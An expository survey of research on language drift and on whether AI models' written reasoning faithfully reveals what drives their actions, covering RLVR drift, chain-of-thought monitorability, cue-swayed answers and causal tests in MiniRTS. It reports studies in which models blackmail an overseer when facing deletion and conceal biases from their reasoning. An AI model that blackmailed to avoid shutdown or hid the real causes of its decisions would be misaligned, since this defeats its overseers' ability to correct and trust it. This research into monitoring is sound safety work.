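Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied drift in a translation chain. One network translates French into English, and a second, which receives only the English, translates it into German. Both are first trained on ordinary translations. The first network is then rewarded based only on how well the second translates into German. Reference translations exist for both steps, so Lee and colleagues could score the English and the German separately. They used BLEU, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how closely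 a text's words and short phrases match a reference translation.

| Training | English (BLEU) | German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| French-to-English network frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Added rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

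When training rewarded only the German result, the German improved but the English became much worse. In one run, the first network used the word "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences, and the second translated it correctly as "kind", the German for child. No training text had connected the two words. As with the reversed buttons, the second network could decode the first network's messages, but they would have misled an English reader. The drift contributed very little to the German, since most of the improvement also occurred when the first network was frozen and its English could not change.

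Lee and colleagues tried two additional rewards. The first comes from a language model that scores how plausible the message is as English. This reward preserves grammar, but a plausible sentence can have nothing to do with the subject. In their invented example, "democracy is a political system" stands for two elephants and a lion. The second comes from a program that scores how well the message matches a photograph of the scene, a technique they call *visual grounding*. This lowers the reward for calling a child a punk, and they saw no such substitutions in the grounded model.

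The words that remained in the messages fit this explanation. Without either added reward, the English messages contained 57 per cent of the articles and similar words in the reference translations and 17 per cent of the verbs. The language model's reward raised these figures to 72 and 18 per cent, and adding the pictures raised them to 74 and 26 per cent. The pictures therefore helped mainly with words that carry content.

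Both rewards also improved the German, so keeping the text close to English doesn't always reduce performance. But pictures can only help preserve the meanings of words for things a camera can show. The map could be used to check "cavalry is close" but not "save money for later". An instruction also describes something that doesn't exist yet, so grounding it means comparing it with the result of the action, as Wu and colleagues did with simulated robot movements.

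*Supervised anchoring* trains the agent on examples in which people used the words. This gives the agent their ordinary meanings at first, but Proposition 1 shows that those meanings may not last. Freezing the executor after imitation preserves its usage completely, including all the mistakes it learned from the human players. In MiniRTS, this would also give up whatever the executor gains from reinforcement. Mixing human examples into later training is a compromise, and how well it preserves meaning will depend on the number of examples and whether they cover the situations in which the agent acts.

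### Reinforcement learning and reasoning text

Developers now train many language models using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards correct final answers. The reward depends on the question and the answer but not on the text in between, the same feature that allowed drift in the signalling game.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR sets no upper limit on how far a model's text can move from human language, whereas supervised training on a fixed set of examples does. The paper measures this distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes large when a model gives very low probability to text that people would write. The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible under this kind of reward, not that it will occur.

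Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit would allow a higher reward, and conclude that readability can't be protected without reducing performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Wrong answers always have some probability in human text, so a model that wrote flawless English and never made a mistake would count as having drifted infinitely far. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, right answers after typical human reasoning would imply that the reasoning had changed its meaning. However, a model could instead get those problems right by learning to write the correct arguments that people write only occasionally.

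Sullivan and Koller's experiment is more informative. They trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised training for each. Three other small language models, acting as stand-in readers, were given the first part of a model's reasoning without the question and predicted the answer the model would submit. Sullivan and Koller repeated this with longer and longer parts, and calculated the area between the resulting curves for the two kinds of training. A negative area means the answer was harder to predict from the text after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

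| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Difference for outside readers | Difference when other runs of the same model read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8 | 23 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3 | 12 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 61 | 79 | +0.02 | +0.56 |

These areas indicate the direction of the effect better than its size, and they are not percentage points. The first column counts an answer as correct even if the untrained model went on writing afterwards. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn when to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model learns new behaviour. The pattern fits, but it comes from three models and one set of problems, and the models also differ in other ways. A text can also score badly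 just because the decisive step comes late.

One of the printed examples does look like a change of meaning. A man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers 30 per cent off. After reinforcement learning, the model writes that the total cost of the dog is $100, subtracts the discount, and answers that the grooming costs $70. The sentences are grammatical and the answer is correct, but "the cost of the dog" now refers to the price of the grooming. A reader could predict the answer from this text and still be wrong about what the model would say if asked for the price of the dog.

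The last column shows that, for Llama and Gemma, runs that differed only in their random starting conditions predicted less well from each other's text after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. This was also true when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Each run seems to have developed its own usage, so learning how one trained model uses words may not help a reader with the next.

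*Monitorability* is how well someone can detect what a model is doing, especially misbehaviour, by reading its reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase monitorability, though hard training problems and longer responses during training made the gains much smaller. The effect of difficulty agrees with Sullivan and Koller's explanation.

### High legibility scores and what they miss

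Direct ratings of large models' reasoning text have been reassuring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rate this text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using only hard problems that the models had answered correctly. On a scale where 100 is perfect, five models trained to reason scored between 97.3 and 99.9, and no text received a rating below 2 out of 4. The main faults were repetition, convoluted structure and, in DeepSeek-R1, an occasional switch to Chinese.

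These scores are evidence against severe loss of grammar or clarity in those models, but they can't rule out semantic drift. The rating measures whether a person could follow the text, which Emmons and colleagues deliberately keep separate from whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. "Build swordman" would get full marks even if the executor always built spearmen in response. The language model doing the rating may also follow text that a person couldn't, although it is instructed to judge whether a person could. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in.

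Newer models appear to be harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the leading developers have published. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, but described its reasoning as legible and informative. These statements don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or of changes in what words mean. OpenAI also reported that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so part of the decrease may come from reasoning that Astra doesn't write down.

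In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' own reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume it did so because the originals were hard to read. Anyone who forecasts an agent's actions from such an interpretation relies on the translator having learned how that agent uses words. Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that separate training runs drift in different directions. If so, a translator that works well for one agent needs to be tested again on the next.

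## Causes of action that the text leaves out

Suppose a person reads "build spearman" and predicts a spearman, but the agent trains an archer. The mistake could have at least six causes:

- The text is too general. It doesn't rule out training an archer first and a spearman later.
- The executor responded to a detail of the situation that the person overlooked, such as an approaching dragon.
- Training has shifted the meaning of "spearman".
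- Something that the text never mentions, such as an older order, affected the choice.
- The executor picked the archer by chance from several likely actions.
- The person misread the text.

More detailed instructions would help people predict an agent's actions if the text was too general, but no amount of detail would let them predict a choice that the executor makes at random. Accuracy can be low in either case, so to find the cause, an experimenter has to go back to the point where the prediction failed and change one thing at a time.

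| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Text too general | Compare the action with the text | The text allows both the action and the forecast |
| Detail of the situation | Keep the text and change one visible detail | The action changes |
| Shifted word meaning | Keep the situation and swap the text | Each order reliably produces something other than what it names |
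| Unmentioned influence | Keep the text and the visible scene, and change something the text doesn't mention | The action changes |
| Randomness | Restore the moment and rerun the agent | The action varies between runs |
| Reader error | Give readers feedback, then test them on new moments | Accuracy rises, although the executor uses words normally |

It makes sense to rerun the agent first, because a different action after a swap is weak evidence that the swap caused it if the action also varies between identical runs. In the tests that keep the text the same, the experimenter must also stop the instructor from writing a new order. No published study appears to have applied all of these tests to one agent.

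### A worked case from MiniRTS

All the numbers in this example are invented. Enemy cavalry is in view, and the agent has the money and buildings to train any soldier. The current order is "build spearman". A person who sees the map and this order predicts a spearman, but the agent trains an archer. The experimenter restores the game to that moment and runs the executor 200 times under each of five conditions.

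| Change | Trains the soldier named in the current order (%) | Trains an archer (%) | Does something else (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 84 | 6 |
| Current order becomes "build cavalry" | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Enemy cavalry removed | 8 | 85 | 7 |
| Older order "keep making archers" deleted | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| Older order deleted, and current order becomes "build cavalry" | 86 | 6 | 8 |

The executor trains an archer in 84 per cent of the unchanged runs, so the choice was not a fluke. Swapping the current order or removing the enemy cavalry does not change this result beyond chance. But once the older order is removed, the executor trains whichever soldier is named in the current order, so it does use the text, and the words have kept their meanings. An experimenter who ran only the first two tests might wrongly conclude that the executor ignores its text. The person was wrong because the earlier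 order had more influence than the one on the screen.

The real MiniRTS executor could behave like this. Hu and colleagues gave it the last five instructions because some units may still be following an older one, such as an order to keep scouting. It also receives the time since each instruction and the last known state of enemy units that have gone out of view. A separate yes-or-no output can make every unit continue its previous action. A person who sees only the current map and instruction has none of this information. In the example, the older order is a hidden determinant for that person but not for someone who can read all five instructions.

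Retraining the reader requires many moments rather than one. Suppose people who see only the current order predict 58 per cent of actions correctly, and 63 per cent after practice with feedback. People who see all five orders start at 66 per cent and reach 81. Reruns put the ceiling at 88 per cent. The 42 points of error in the first score then divide as follows:

- 12 points come from the executor's randomness (100 − 88)
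- 5 points disappear with practice (63 − 58)
- 18 more disappear when practised readers also see the older orders (81 − 63)
- 7 points remain unexplained (88 − 81).

This division depends on which step comes first. If readers receive the older orders before they practice, the orders account for only 8 points and practice for 15, because people need practice to learn when an older order takes priority. Experimenters should therefore report all four scores instead of assigning each cause a fixed share.

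Improvement with practice doesn't show whether people first misread the text or the agent's use of words had drifted from ordinary English. Someone who reads "create spearman" correctly can still improve with feedback, by learning that the order now produces a swordman. Records of human play can help distinguish the two, since they show what people did when they received the same order.

The choice of replacement text matters too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models in the role of an office assistant that discovers a plan to delete it and an affair it could use for blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the model's reasoning and let it continue. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the final decision, but sentences the model had produced at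 that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. In MiniRTS, the experimenter should therefore swap in orders that the instructor could plausibly have issued at that moment. Otherwise the test may underestimate how much the text matters.

### The belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes of an agent's moves in both its text and its internal states. The agent, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid. At each step it received the whole grid as text, wrote its reasoning, and moved left, right, up or down. The reasoning is the bottleneck text the agent acts through, but the bottleneck is leaky because the model can still consult the grid when it chooses a move.

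They measured whether each move made sense given what the model appeared to believe and want:

1. **Estimate the beliefs.** Classifiers called *probes* read the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open from the model's activations. Together they give a probability for each of the 142 possible states.
2. **Estimate the values.** *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from choices to preferences. It gives each state a value g so that moves towards high-value states are the ones the agent tends to make.
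3. **Compare the moves.** The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the chosen move, both averaged over the estimated beliefs.

With T(s, a) for the state that follows action a in state s, the gap is

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))].

In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has an expected value of 3.95. An agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48, the difference between the two values.

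Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the model to move without reasoning to 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to bring moves closer to the model's beliefs and values, but the size of this drop is not very reliable, because the value estimates predicted only 29 per cent of moves without reasoning and 45 per cent with it, when picking one of four moves at random would get 25 per cent. The researchers also fitted these estimates separately for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

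The estimated beliefs also became less precise. The probe's best guess at the agent's position was right 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. This loss of precision can shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over more possible positions makes the moves look more alike. A broader measure, which compares the chosen move with the best move for each possible state, fell by only about half as much, from 0.681 to 0.582.

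Three of the failures are more direct examples of information that doesn't determine the action. In each, the agent moved into a wall, but when Okcu and colleagues asked the model in a separate run whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. A reader who knew that the model could identify the wall would still have mispredicted the move. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, and the separate question may have prompted the model to use information that it did not use when it moved.

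### When the preference settles

Okcu and colleagues tracked how each choice formed by interrupting the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forcing an immediate answer. They recorded the probability of each move and looked for the point after which the most probable move never changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median point was 49 per cent of the way through the text. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

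In 753 decisions, there was also an identifiable sentence in which the text committed to the final move. In all but one of these, the forced answers had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time). The median length of a whole reasoning text was 1,480 tokens.

A person waiting for an explicit announcement would therefore learn the agent's choice late. But part of this delay comes from the definitions. A concluding sentence counts as a commitment only if no later sentence mentions a different move. If the text concludes "right" and then mentions "up" while checking, the commitment moves to a later sentence. The settling point can be identified only in hindsight, because the favourite changed six times on average before it settled, and even a move with a probability above 0.9 had a 9 per cent chance of losing its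 lead later.

Some moves may also have settled early because they were defaults. Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in decisions that ended in "right", but gave the final move only 0.14 in decisions that ended in "up" or "down". Decisions that ended in "right" also settled earliest. The prompt and the model's habits could explain such choices before the text contributed anything.

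Alternatively, an interrupted model may name whichever option it is about to discuss. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found a similar problem with probes. Just before a model named a wrong option in its reasoning, a probe identified that option 97 per cent of the time and the final answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. The problem isn't universal, since the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming option with another model, task and type of probe. It also may not apply to forced answers, because Okcu and colleagues found nearly the same rise in probability when they used only interruptions before the text had mentioned any candidate move.

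How early a choice forms seems to vary between systems. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool. Altering the activations changed this decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning often justified the new decision, which suggests that the activations influenced both the action and the text. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), a model's decision about whether to intervene became clearly readable only near the end of its reasoning. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports a similar late shift for unnecessary tool calls by Qwen3 models.

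### Actions that follow borrowed reasoning

If the text only recorded a choice the model had already made, replacing it should have little effect on the move. Okcu and colleagues tested this by combining the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They made 396 of these pairs, using about 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the original reasoning, and forced the model to answer immediately.

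The model gave the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on passage length, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the agent had originally made on the current grid. With the longest passages, the borrowed reasoning determined the top choice in 69 per cent of mismatched pairs. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced answer in only about 6 per cent of cases.

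The result for the shortest passages is puzzling, because in ordinary runs the first tenth of the reasoning gave the eventual move an average probability of only 0.35. The selection of pairs may explain some of the difference. The borrowed text may also have given the model a false position. Early reasoning mostly describes the grid, and all the grids had the same walls, so the model could have worked out a sensible move for the position described in the text instead of the one shown on the grid. A person who noticed this conflict would predict better from the text.

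Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the runner-up was the correct move. Where the eventual move still had a probability below 0.7, the runner-up became the most likely move every time. Where that probability was 0.95 or higher, it still did so 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed the most likely move in only 9.6 per cent of cases. However, the added sentence named the runner-up just before the forced answer, so the model may partly have been copying it.

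Macar and colleagues found much weaker effects from handwritten sentences, probably because they let the model continue reasoning and it often ignored or overrode the insertion. Okcu and colleagues' results show how the text affects the model's preference at that moment, but not what the agent would have done after finishing its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted whole reasons in the text, such as a reason for leaving Einstein out of an answer. As its title indicates, planted reasoning can change the output without the model disclosing this.

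Early settling and the effect of borrowed text are compatible. Early settling shows that the agent's preference often forms before it is stated in the text, so something other than that statement must have caused it, but the cause could still be elsewhere in the text. Only 37 per cent of decisions settled before a candidate move had appeared in the text, and about two thirds of the sentences before the settling point described the grid. A sentence such as "The key is two cells above me" can steer the agent upwards long before it writes "so I will go up".

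To test whether people can recognise these early causes, an experimenter could cut the reasoning at the settling point and ask people to predict the move, with and without the text. Poor moves would be the most useful to test, because people can often work out a good move from the grid alone. If the text improved their forecasts of poor moves, it would contain more of the cause than the late announcement suggests. If it didn't, the preference probably came from a default, an internal state, or wording that influences the model but gives people little information.

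Some of a model's computation may not appear in its text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem, and found that many leading models answered more accurately. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent. Reading the filler would not show a person how the model had used the extra tokens.

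### Cues that sway answers without appearing in the reasoning

To study influences that a model's written reasoning leaves out, researchers have mostly added cues to questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues such as a claim that an authority favoured a particular answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Later tests used models trained to reason at length. Young reports that, in a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

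Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed an answer, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same texts gave overall results up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users.

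The strongest models now mostly ignore planted hints, as Mayne and colleagues noted, but an agent encounters many less obvious cues in ordinary work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences before asking for advice. In one scenario, the question was how to vote on resettling refugees, and the cue revealed the user's politics. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

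For every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the model had to infer that preference from raw material. It was also less likely to do so when the cue came from a tool result rather than a user message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. This is a concern for forecasts about agents, which get much of their information from tools.

The study probably counts some coincidences as influence. Each scenario had two sides, so an answer that ignored the cue could still match the user's preference. Answers matched it in 43 to 58 per cent of cases, close to what random choices would give. Gema and colleagues left out cases in which the model already took a firm position without a cue, but this doesn't rule out coincidental matches in the rest. If cues from tools had less influence, more of the matches there would be coincidences, and in those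 cases there would be no influence to mention in the reasoning.

A more direct test is to change one detail and compare the decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) did this with job, loan and university applications, using seven language models. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, but approved the other, treating the same debts as acceptable. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Gender, race and knowledge of Spanish also influenced some models' decisions but were rarely cited in their reasoning.

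Unlike the MiniRTS test, this comparison let the model write new reasoning for each version. It therefore shows that religion affected the decision, but not whether the effect passed through the text. Macar and colleagues investigated that question with hints:

1. A model answers a question with a hint that a professor favours a particular wrong answer.
2. The researchers select reasoning that reaches the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
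3. They move the first part of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint.
4. The model finishes the reasoning 100 times, and they count how often it gives the hinted answer.

They repeated this for 40 questions, with longer and longer passages. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they transferred more of the text, even though the hint was gone. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to bring up and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in reasoning written with a hint.

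Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". It allows forward prediction, since a person can follow the slanted argument to the answer it supports without knowing about the professor. But the same person would have no reason to expect a different answer if the experimenter removed the hint. An unmentioned cue doesn't have to be a hidden determinant, since the professor's opinion is visible in the prompt even though nothing in the agent's reasoning indicates that it matters.

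### Why accurate predictions do not prove faithfulness

A reader can predict an agent correctly from text that has no effect on the agent, for example when the reader and the agent share defaults. In the key-and-door grid, a person would take the shortest route to the key, and the move the model currently favoured was a shortest-route move at 76.7 per cent of the interruptions. A person could often name the same move by working out the route without the reasoning. If they had also read "I should go up to the key", they might credit the text with a prediction they could have made without it. He, Shorrer and Xia found that people tend to expect an AI to choose as they would, so people can easily mistake a shared default for an understanding of the agent.

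Prediction gain removes some of this error by subtracting the accuracy of people who see only the situation. But a positive gain doesn't prove that the text affected the action. The newcomer to MiniRTS in the earlier example predicted better after reading "build spearman", even though the executor was responding only to the enemy cavalry. If the instruction always matches what the executor would do by default, the experimenter can't tell whether the text had any effect by collecting more forecasts, however accurate.

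The test is informative only when the instruction and the executor's default disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they match in 98 of 100 moments. People who always trust the instruction will be right 100 times if the executor follows the text and 98 times if it always follows its default. That difference could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary accuracy test. If the experimenter instead selects 50 moments in which the two conflict, the same people will be right 50 times if the executor follows the text and 0 times if it follows its default. When ordinary play has too few conflicts, the experimenter can create more by swapping the text.

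Macar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B screened job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Similarly, the decision line written by Wang's poker players predicted their actions well, but their stated reasons may not account for those actions.

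Stated motives can mislead in a similar way. In the blackmail scenario, some of the reasoning texts contained sentences about the assistant's own survival. When Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and made sure that the idea did not return later in the text, the decision about whether to blackmail hardly changed. A reader who took survival as the motive might have wrongly expected no blackmail without those sentences. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues caution that self-preservation could still play a role inside the models without appearing in the text.

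The opposite inference can fail too, because text may omit a cause and still pass on its effect. The job screening compared applications under names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. On average, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning accounted statistically for 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. That is reasonable if faithfulness only requires the written steps to lead to the answer, but this definition is too weak for someone who wants to know what the model would have decided about the same application under another name.
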